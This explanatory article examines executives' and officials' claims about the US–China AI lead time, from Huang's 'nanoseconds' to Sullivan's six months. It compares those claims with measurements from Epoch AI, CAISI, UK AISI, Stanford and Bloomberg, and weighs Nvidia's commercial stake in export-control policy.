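# What executives and officials say about AI lead times, and how it compares with measurements

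## What a claim about AI lead time can mean

Lead time in artificial intelligence is the time one developer or country needs to reach a level of capability that another has already reached. The same interval is called a lag when describing the one behind. Executives and officials quote figures for it in speeches and interviews, mostly about the United States and China, and often while Washington is deciding which computer chips American firms may sell abroad. Their figures are hard to reconcile. In September 2025 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told a podcast that the Chinese were "nanoseconds behind us", according to a transcript in The Singju Post (2025). In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, formerly President Joe Biden's national security adviser, told a Harvard audience that the American lead was "six months or so", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan,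 Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

"Nanoseconds" is a figure of speech that can't be defined as a measurement. Even the question both men seemed to be answering, "How far behind is China?", is much vaguer than it sounds. It leaves open what the speaker is comparing, whose work counts, which models count, and from which end to measure the time.

### Chips or models, countries or companies

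Huang made the remark after mocking the beliefs that China could never build AI chips, can't manufacture, and is years behind. Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us* took it to be about China's AI, while TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang says China is 'nanoseconds behind' the US* took it to be about chip development. The transcript allows either reading. *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Huang repeated the phrase about six weeks later in a written statement, this time about "the AI race", which could still cover both.

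The gap in chipmaking and the gap in AI models can differ in size and change independently. A country can be far behind in making chips but much less far behind in models if its firms buy, rent or smuggle foreign chips. Sullivan said that China produces only about four percent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 percent. These percentages compare quantities, and there is no obvious way to convert them into a lead in months.

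"China" is also shorthand. A country's lag normally means the gap between its best model and the other country's best, whichever companies made them. On that basis Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The results of individual companies overlap much more. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models) into one number per model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157 on it. That was higher than any model xAI, Meta or Google had released by then, though the margins of error overlap. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models each scored about 162. So that month it would have been correct to say both that a Chinese company was ahead of Google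 and that China was behind the United States.

### Which models count

The frontier consists of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. Only the developers know exactly where it is, because they use their new models privately before selling them. The released frontier, the best models the public can use, can therefore differ from the internal frontier, the best models that developers hold privately.

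*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), gives three dates for roughly one level of capability. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, the company announced it on 7 April, and the public got Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same strength, on 9 June. The first and last dates are three and a half months apart, and a rival that reached that level in July could measure its lag from any of the three. The February date is uncertain, because scaling01 warns that the employees may have had a different version from the one Anthropic announced.

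Outsiders can rarely get even this much information about unreleased models, so nearly all published measurements describe the best released ones. A lab's chief executive knows what the lab's unreleased models can do and may have them in mind when speaking. Listeners usually can't tell which models the executive means.

A claim about developers' best models can also differ greatly from a claim about the models that most people and businesses use. On 23 April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores about 162 on Epoch's index. Twelve days later it released GPT-5.5 Instant, a lighter model that scores about 144. At the frontier's recent pace, that 18-point gap amounts to more than fifteen months of progress. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on American technological competitiveness and shared the stage with Sullivan, agreed that the United States was ahead on frontier models but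 still called the race increasingly "neck and neck". His evidence included how fast China was spreading cheap models around the world, which concerns adoption.

### Looking back and looking forward

There are still two ways to count the months. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach what the leader has now.

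In a hypothetical example, a developer called Alder leads another called Birch, and a single test captures everything anyone cares about. On 1 July, Birch finishes a model that scores 60 and releases it the same day.

- Alder released a model that scores 60 on 1 May. Birch is **two months** behind.
- Alder's staff had been using that model since 1 January. Birch is **six months** behind.
- Alder's staff now have a model that scores 75, and Birch improves by 1.25 points a month, so it needs a year to get there. Birch is **twelve months** behind.

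All three statements are true. (If Alder has released nothing since May, a customer who compares the two firms' products on 1 July will find no gap at all, which is a fourth true answer.)

The lag rises from two months to six when we switch from the released to the internal frontier. It rises from six to twelve when we look forward instead of backward, though the gap is 15 points in both cases. The backward-looking lag is the gap divided by the leader's speed. Alder went from 60 to 75 in six months, or 2.5 points a month, so the lag is 15 ÷ 2.5 = 6 months. The forward-looking lag is the gap divided by the follower's speed, or 15 ÷ 1.25 = 12 months. The two lags would be equal if both firms moved at the same steady pace. If the follower is faster than the leader, its forward-looking lag is shorter than its backward-looking one, and it will eventually catch up.

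scaling01 notes that people who quote a lag mostly mean the backward-looking kind, because the forward-looking kind is a forecast. It depends on guesses about the follower's future computing power and staff, and about how much AI will speed up the work. The spread in the invented case is realistic. For Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated a lag of about one and a half months on one index, about five months on another, and nine to eleven months looking forward.

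### Why a month is not a fixed amount

A lag in months doesn't measure how much capability improves in that time, and the rate of improvement has changed. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer), the frontier on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the older kind of model.

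If a follower stays seven points behind the leader, its lag is 14 months at the old pace and six months at the new one. The lag more than halves because the leader now covers those seven points faster, even though the follower is no closer on the scale. Conversely, a follower that stays six months behind goes from three points behind at the old pace to seven at the new one.

Other measures show a similar speed-up. The evaluation group METR measures "time horizons", meaning the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, these horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. At the earlier rate, a six-month lead meant handling tasks about 1.7 times as long as the rival's models could, while at the faster rate it means about 3.2 times as long.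 So a speaker who claims a six-month lead in 2026 is describing a bigger advantage than one who claimed the same lead in 2023.

### Export controls, open weights and distillation

Three pieces of background come up in almost every argument about the lead.

Export controls are the US rules that limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department introduced the current rules in October 2022 and has revised them several times. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, such as the H20, which the US government has blocked at some times and allowed at others. The rules are meant to keep China's AI behind, so any estimate of the lag also implies a judgment about whether they work.

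An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many of the strongest, including Kimi K3, are Chinese. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. This is a different comparison from China versus the United States, because American firms also publish open-weight models and some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are available only through the developer's own service.

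Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has said several times that it traced such attempts to Chinese labs, and scaling01 thinks distillation explains some of China's recent gains, though nobody outside the labs knows how much. A follower can distil only from models it can access, mostly released ones, so a short lag behind the released frontier may be the result of copying and doesn't show that the follower could match or pass that frontier alone.

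### Who has an interest in the answer

An interested party is a speaker who stands to gain or lose money, votes or a policy they want, depending on whether others believe the claim. Nvidia is the clearest example. Export controls reduced its sales in China, and if China is nearly level anyway, those sales seem to have been lost for nothing. Huang ran the company until Nvidia announced his resignation in November 2026. In the same interview as the "nanoseconds" remark, one of the hosts, the investor Brad Gerstner, put to him the sceptic's view that "Jensen just wants to sell more chips". Huang replied that wanting the American economy to grow "doesn't make me wrong". He was right that an interest doesn't make a claim false, though it is a reason to check the claim.

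Chip sellers are not the only ones with an interest in how large the lead appears. American labs raise money on being ahead, and can cite a shrinking lead when they ask for tighter controls. A small gap helps Chinese and European developers win customers. Officials have policies to defend. Sullivan, who served in the administration that wrote the October 2022 rules, credited the American lead largely to access to advanced chips. That claim supports his administration's policy, but it may also be true.

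Government bodies also do some of the measuring. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which belongs to the Department of Commerce. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Neither sells chips or models, but the Department of Commerce, which administers the export controls, has a policy stake in CAISI's findings.

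### Why the size of a lead matters

People usually care about AI lead times because of their effect on military and economic power. scaling01 argues that if models keep improving at their present rate for two or three more years, they will do work that takes people months or years, and the first country to have them will gain a large strategic advantage in software alone. In *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, Croucher (2026) concluded, as many in Washington do, that once AI starts building AI, the United States must not lose its edge and should accelerate.

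A leader could also use its lead time to improve safety. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, were calling for a slower pace at the frontier so that oversight could improve. Huang wanted the country to move as fast as it could without releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Sullivan warned of a "race to the bottom" in which each side is too intent on beating the other to take precautions.

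The forward-looking lag, counted from the internal frontier, is how long a leader could pause before its rival caught up. Of the lead-time figures, speakers quote this one least and outsiders find it hardest to estimate. In the invented case, if Alder stops all work on 1 July and Birch carries on as before, Birch draws level twelve months later. If Alder used the two-month figure instead, it would conclude that it had almost no time to stop and test. The twelve-month figure could still be wrong in either direction. Birch might speed up, with more chips or with its own models helping in the research. It might also slow down if it had been learning by distilling Alder's releases, because a pause at Alder would leave it with nothing new to copy.

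## How evaluators turn test scores into months

Evaluators calculate a lag in months from test scores. They need a common scale for all models and a rule for when two models count as equal. They then find when the leader was last at the follower's current level and count the months since. Their choices can change the lag by several months, even if nobody tests a new model.

### Matching dates on Epoch's index

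The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is scaled so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch estimates every other score by fitting a statistical model to results from dozens of benchmarks. Few models have results on every benchmark, so a typical score has a margin of error of two or three points.

To measure the gap between the United States and China, Epoch AI goes through four steps:

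1. For each country, keep only the models that were the country's best on the day they came out. Drop the earliest one on each side (Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan's Baichuan1-7B), which probably wasn't at the true frontier.
2. For each day, take the score of the best Chinese model.
3. Find the last time the best American model was the same or worse. Scores within one point of each other count as the same.
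4. Count the time from then to the day in question, and average over all the days.

This method gave an average lag of seven months for 2023 to 2025. The longest lag was 14 months, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 until a Chinese model first passed it in May 2024.

For example, in the scores Epoch published with that analysis, the best Chinese model on 1 October 2025 was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with 145.28. China had therefore matched an early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had led the American models with 144.03 until OpenAI released o3. It had not yet matched o3, whose score of 146.76 was 1.48 points higher than Qwen3-Max's and outside the one-point allowance. The American frontier therefore moved past the Chinese level when o3 was released on 16 April 2025, which was 168 days, or five and a half months, before 1 October.

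On 2 October the lag was 169 days. It grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a model that matches a later American one, and then it drops at once.

| Date | Best Chinese score so far | Time since o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | 145.26 | 3.3 months |
| 1 October 2025 | 145.28 | 5.5 months |
| 6 November 2025 | 145.28 | 6.7 months |
| 31 December 2025 | 145.28 | 8.5 months |

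Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek released V3.2 in these months, but none of them scored noticeably higher than the Qwen3 model that Alibaba had released on 25 July. The lag grows until a Chinese model scores noticeably higher than its predecessors, then drops suddenly. A speaker who quotes the lag on the day of such a release will give a much smaller number than one who quoted it the day before.

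The 3.3 months in the first row is lower than the four-month minimum that Epoch reports. Epoch may have counted from the release of the American model that China had matched (Gemini 2.5 Pro, in late March) rather than the one it hadn't (o3). From 25 March to 25 July is exactly four months. The same reading fits DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, which came out five weeks after OpenAI's o1, which it did not match, and a little over four months after o1-mini, which it did. Epoch's written description fits the later starting date, but its published minimum fits the earlier one. The choice changes the result by about three weeks for 1 October and by three months for DeepSeek-R1.

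Scores on the index also change, because Epoch refits it as new results come in. Kimi K2 Thinking had 145.05 in the scores published with the seven-month result and 146.11 in Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026, while o3 went from 146.76 to 147.06. The newer scores are 0.95 points apart, so the two models now count as level, and China's lag is counted from June 2025, when OpenAI released o3-pro. The lag on 6 November 2025 therefore falls from 6.7 months to 4.9, though neither model had changed. Score changes of this size are well inside the margins of error. Epoch's original range for Qwen3-Max, for example, ran from about 140 to 153.

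The seven-month average is still useful, because averaging over three years smooths out the sawtooth pattern. But a difference of a month or two between the lags on two particular dates is not very meaningful.

### Dividing the gap by the trend

A quicker way to convert points to months is to divide the gap between the best two models by the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

The two methods can give very different results. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), written for Epoch, compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average gap was eight points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of seven to 11. At 14 points a year, eight points is about seven months, but matching dates gave the four months in the title.

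Most of the difference comes from the rule for calling two models level. Edwards and Emberson used a statistical test instead of a one-point allowance. They resampled the benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. They counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the refits. This rule is lenient, because an open model can trail in 94 percent of the refits and still count as level. Epoch AI reports that the average lag would be six months if the open model's central score had to exceed the closed model's.

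For example, on 28 May 2026, the last day of the period studied, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, and the best closed model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

- Dividing the gap of 7.75 points by the trend gives 6.6 months.
- The first closed model to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025. Matching dates on central scores gives 6.3 months.
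- Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro were ahead by less than three points. If the margin of error lets Kimi K2.6 count as level with both, the clock restarts on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and the lag is 3.7 months.

A four-month lag of this kind means that the best open model is statistically hard to distinguish from the best closed model of four months ago. Six or seven months is the better central estimate. Anyone who quotes the four-month figure should add that it favours the follower. Epoch gives two more reasons to think it is low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and the leading closed labs don't always release their best models.

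The rest of the disagreement arises because the two methods respond to different events. When the leader releases something much better, the gap in points widens immediately, but the date on which the leader passed the follower's level doesn't change. On Epoch's September scores, the gap between Kimi K2.6 and the American frontier grew from 7.6 points on 22 April 2026 to 10.7 points on 23 April, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro that day. Division gives a lag of 6.5 months on the first day and 9.2 months on the second, while matching dates gives 5.1 months on both. If nobody releases anything for half a year, the gap in points stays the same and the date-matched lag grows by six months.

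In the autumn of 2025, dividing the score gap by the trend rate gave a shorter lag than matching dates. On 1 October the best Chinese model was 4.7 points behind GPT-5, a lag of four months by division and five and a half by date matching. The methods differed because the American frontier had barely moved for two months, while the matched lag kept growing. Date matching follows the definition of a backward-looking lag more closely. Division better reflects a leader that has just pulled away, but it assumes that the leader always improves at the same rate.

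The estimated lag also depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months over nearly the same period. The estimates differ partly because Meta, an American company, made the best open models for some of that time. Epoch AI may also have used different rules in each case for deciding when one model had matched another.

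In the scores of 1 September 2026, Kimi K3 was still the best Chinese model, 5.15 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch did not state a lag for these scores, but its one-point rule gives 5.9 months and division gives 4.4 months.

All of these figures describe past gaps, so none of them shows how the gap would change if American labs slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, split Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and the help American models give Chinese researchers. A benchmark score combines both parts, so matching dates cannot separate them.

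### CAISI and the statistics of exams

The US government's testing body, CAISI, didn't always put its results in months. CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks in November 2025 and called it the most capable model from any Chinese developer at its release, but gave no lag. A single figure would have been hard to state because the gap varied so much between benchmarks. On a set of competition mathematics problems from 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking got 93.1 percent and GPT-5 got 91.8, which would put China level with the US. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi K2 Thinking got 40.0 percent and GPT-5 got 73.5. Claude Opus 4, a model more than five months older than Kimi K2 Thinking, got 46.9, which would put China at least five months behind.

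A single lag needs a single number for each model. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it got that number from item response theory (IRT), a method that exam boards use to estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. The models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. CAISI used the simplest version, in which the probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

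p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The odds that a model solves a task, meaning the probability of solving it divided by the probability of failing, are e to the power θ − δ, where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore solves it half the time. When two models try the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference between their abilities. This lets evaluators compare models that took different sets of tests, provided the tests overlap enough.

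Each model has only one θ, so the formula cannot represent a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking, as Kimi K2 Thinking roughly was. It assigns such a model a middling ability, which depends on how much weight each subject gets. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain.

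CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 400 points on this kind of scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by 10^(460/400), or about 14. (CAISI's May report rounds this to a threefold increase for every 200 points, which would give 12.5.) GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 60 percent of the time on one that DeepSeek solves 10 percent of the time.

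To estimate the lead in months, CAISI drew one trend line through the best American models over time and another through the best Chinese ones. The American line was about eight months ahead. As a check, CAISI noted that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

In DeepSeek's own technical report, by contrast, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose. CAISI's detailed results explain much of the six-month difference. CAISI weights each domain equally, and the weights below apply that rule to the nine benchmarks it reports for DeepSeek.

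| Domain | Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 1/5 | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 1/5 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 1/10 | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 1/10 | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 1/10 | 79% | 72% | 74% |
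| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 1/10 | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 1/15 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 1/15 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 1/15 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

On the first three rows, which carry half of the total weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro is 33 to 39 points behind GPT-5.5 and well behind Claude Opus 4.6. On the last six rows it is never more than seven points behind GPT-5.5 and beats Claude Opus 4.6 on four, so those rows alone would support DeepSeek's view. The mathematics tests hardly separate the models, since every model in CAISI's comparison, including OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini, scored 90 percent or more on each of them.

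Both figures come from real test results. Which one is more accurate depends on whether the first three benchmarks should have the weight they were given.

### Private tests and a government examiner

The obvious objection is that a US agency has found US models to be better, partly on tests that nobody else can run. A commenter raised it in a Hacker News discussion titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. The commenter's own, charitable reading was that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public benchmarks and that the model was weaker on unfamiliar tasks. But the commenter also noted that testing agents is error-prone. An examiner who overlooks bugs more readily for some models than for others can skew the result, and a Chinese government body running the same evaluation might reach the opposite conclusion.

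CAISI can answer some of these criticisms. It fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it can't have picked them for their results. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with the settings that DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. It also published a finding in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs.

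Of the three benchmarks that matter most, the complaint about secret tests applies only to PortBench, which CAISI built and hasn't published. The semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 belong to the ARC Prize Foundation, a private organisation, and CAISI assembled CTF-Archive-Diamond from challenges on a platform that Arizona State University developed. DeepSeek did about as badly on those two as on PortBench. But CAISI ran only some of the cyber tasks on DeepSeek V4 Pro and used the statistical model to fill in the rest, so the 32 percent cyber score, which carries a fifth of the weight, is partly an estimate.

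Evaluators keep some tests secret because once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in training data, and developers can practise on them. A good score may then reflect familiarity more than ability. Epoch, which is not backed by a government, also finds that open models are weaker on private benchmarks.

Other evaluators' results are a better check on CAISI's findings than its own assurances. On Epoch's September scores, DeepSeek V4 Pro has 149.2 and GPT-5 has 150.0, which counts as level under Epoch's rule and matches CAISI's conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute ran 70 tests of narrow cyber capabilities and placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, according to *Import AI 465*, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (Clark, 2026). That position puts the model five to eight and a half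 months behind. The institute found that recent open models in general lagged by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and by somewhat more on simulated attacks that take many steps.

Three evaluators using different tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro at or slightly above the level of GPT-5, and none of their results supports a two-month gap. American bias is an unlikely explanation for this.

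Fixing the list in advance doesn't show that it was the right list. CAISI gave hacking the same weight as all of natural science, which makes more sense for a body that worries about security than for a company choosing a chatbot. Its wider publications also mix measurement with policy. Its first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, announced "shortcomings and risks", and CAISI listed censorship and dangers to US national security next to performance. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking measured how often the model's answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points (about 26 percent of the time in Chinese). These are legitimate things to test, but they reflect the agency's policy role.

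CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap dates from May 2026. The July *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking and did not estimate the gap in months.

### Why a percentage is not a lead time

Two widely quoted measurements express the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, concluded that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", at 2.7 percent as of March. Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial data company's research arm, put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. It was about 3 percent by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing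 AI gap with US* (2026).

To convert a percentage gap in test scores into months, evaluators need to know how fast the leader's score is rising. A 3 percent gap is about three months if the best American score rises by 1 percent a month, but a year if it rises by a quarter of a percent a month.

On Epoch's index, a small percentage gap between scores can correspond to a lag of months or years. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores only 16 percent below GPT-5, from August 2025, despite nearly two and a half years of rapid progress between them. On 1 October 2025, the best Chinese model scored 3 percent below the best American one, and the lag was five and a half months.

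Stanford's 2.7 percent has another problem: it is a percentage of Arena scores, and the zero point of that scale is arbitrary. Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A formula much like the one used for chess ratings turns the votes into scores. The gap was 39 points on ratings of around 1,450. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, each model's chance of winning a vote would stay the same, but the gap would shrink from 2.7 percent to 1.6 percent.

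With a 39-point lead, the best American model would win about 56 percent of head-to-head votes against the best Chinese model, by the usual formula of 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)). That edge is modest, and a casual user could easily miss it.

CAISI's 460-point gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro is on the same kind of scale and dates from the same spring. A 39-point gap multiplies the odds by 1.25, and a 460-point gap multiplies them by 14. The two results are compatible because Arena records which answers people prefer to their own questions, while CAISI records whether a model can complete difficult tasks. The weaker model is often good enough for everyday questions, so voters split almost evenly. A Chinese company selling a chatbot is right to cite the Arena gap, but the CAISI gap is far more relevant to a government worried about cyberattacks.

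The fall in Stanford's gap may also mix two kinds of measurement. TNW's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares the 2.7 percent gap with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Percentage points normally describe the share of test questions a model gets right, which is not comparable with a ratio of Arena ratings such as the 2.7 percent. The gap certainly shrank, but these figures are not enough to tell by how much.

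### Who pays the evaluators

| Evaluator | Who pays | Recent figure | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Mostly philanthropic grants | 5.9 months (its one-point rule applied to its scores) | September 2026 |
| CAISI | US Department of Commerce | About 8 months | May 2026 |
| UK AISI | British government | 4 to 7 months (open models, cyber only) | July 2026 |
| Stanford AI Index | University and sponsors | 2.7 percent | March 2026 |
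| Bloomberg Intelligence | Bloomberg's subscribers | About 3 percent | October 2026 |

Epoch AI is a non-profit whose largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds research on AI risks. OpenAI has also paid it for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that counts towards the index. People in the field objected in January 2025 when they learned that OpenAI had access to most of the problems. If that access helped at all, it would have made the American frontier look slightly better, but one benchmark among dozens can't explain a gap of several months.

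Past editions of Stanford's AI Index have listed Google and OpenAI among their supporters. Both would presumably prefer to be far ahead, so their funding seems unlikely to explain the Index's finding that the gap had closed. Bloomberg Intelligence writes for investors and has no obvious reason to favour either country.

CAISI has the clearest stake in the result because its parent department administers export controls, but it's less clear which result would serve its interests. A long lag can suggest that the controls are working and should stay, or that America has room to sell China more chips. A short lag can suggest that the controls have failed, or that they need to be tighter.

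## Nvidia and other chip sellers

It is easier to tell which result would suit Nvidia than which would suit CAISI. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models, and it publishes how much it earns in China. Jensen Huang has made more public statements about the gap than any other chip executive. Nvidia reinstated him as chief executive on 23 November 2026, eleven days after he resigned.

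### What China is worth to Nvidia

Huang says Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips before the export controls. Nvidia's annual reports show that the October 2022 controls didn't hurt its Chinese revenue for long. The revenue figures include Hong Kong and all of Nvidia's products.

| Fiscal year ending | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|
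| January 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| January 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| January 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| January 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

Nvidia's revenue from China roughly tripled in the last two years of the table, partly because it sold chips it had weakened to comply with the rules. China's share fell only because sales elsewhere grew faster. The serious damage came in April 2025, when the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

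Huang lobbied, and the administration relented in July. In exchange, Nvidia and AMD, its main American rival, agreed in August to pay 15 percent of their revenue from AI chip sales to China. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 for a 25 percent payment, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025). The Commerce Department has allowed some of those sales case by case since January 2026. But by then Beijing was encouraging Chinese firms to buy from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, as the Associated Press reported in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no sales of AI chips to Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

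In August 2025 Huang told analysts that China would be worth about $50 billion to Nvidia that year if it could sell competitive products there. That is $12.5 billion a quarter, and Nvidia's total revenue was about $57 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so full access might have added about a fifth. A year later, quarterly revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion, and the same sales would add about a tenth. Nvidia is thriving without China but would still gain billions from a change of policy. Investors who already expect no sales there would lose nothing if Huang failed to get the policy changed.

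Nvidia has another, larger financial interest in Americans building data centres quickly, because most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. A warning that China is catching up can serve both interests.

### From "nanoseconds" to "China is going to win"

When Huang made the "nanoseconds" remark in September 2025, Washington had already reopened H20 sales, and Chinese officials were urging firms not to buy the chips. He concluded that American companies had "to go compete" in China, which is much easier to defend if the gap is tiny. He could have meant that Chinese firms would soon be able to replace Nvidia's chips, so a ban would only give them the market, or that China was close behind in AI generally, so the controls had failed to hold it back. Both readings support selling to China, so Nvidia had little reason to clarify which he meant.

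On 4 November the White House press secretary said that selling China Blackwell, Nvidia's most powerful chip line at the time, was "not something we're interested in" (Combs, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington*). The next day Huang told the Financial Times, at its conference in London, that "China is going to win the AI race". He pointed to China's cheaper energy and lighter regulation, and complained that American states were considering rules that could add up to 50 new sets of regulations (Axios, *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*, 2025). Within hours Nvidia published a softer statement from him, which Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks* treated as a retreat. In it he again put China "nanoseconds behind America" and added that America had to win by racing ahead and "winning developers".

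Both statements could be true if China is advancing faster, because the first is a forecast of who will win and the second is about who leads now.

The forecast suited Nvidia even if it never sold another chip in China, because cheap energy and light regulation would also let Americans build more data centres. But the argument was risky, because people who already distrusted Nvidia took a narrow gap as a reason to sell China fewer chips. The House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party replied that China had been in Nvidia's backyard for years, and accused the company of helping a blacklisted Chinese firm.

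### The five layers of December 2025

A month later John Hamre, who runs the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, asked Huang whether America was really losing. Huang joked that the Financial Times line was "a very good headline" and complained that it left out his explanation. He then divided AI into five layers and judged each one separately (CSIS transcript, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, 2025).

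| Layer | Huang's judgment |
|---|---|
| Energy | China has twice as much as the United States, and its supply is growing while America's is flat |
| Chips | The United States is "generations ahead" |
| Infrastructure | An American AI data centre takes about three years to build, and China builds far faster |
| Models | The best American models are "call it, six months ahead", but China is "way ahead" on open source |
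| Applications | About 80 percent of Chinese people expect AI to do more good than harm, and Americans are the reverse |

This is Huang's clearest account of the gap. His six-month estimate for models is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025. It is also much longer than "nanoseconds", and if that earlier remark was about chips, "generations ahead" is a much larger gap too.

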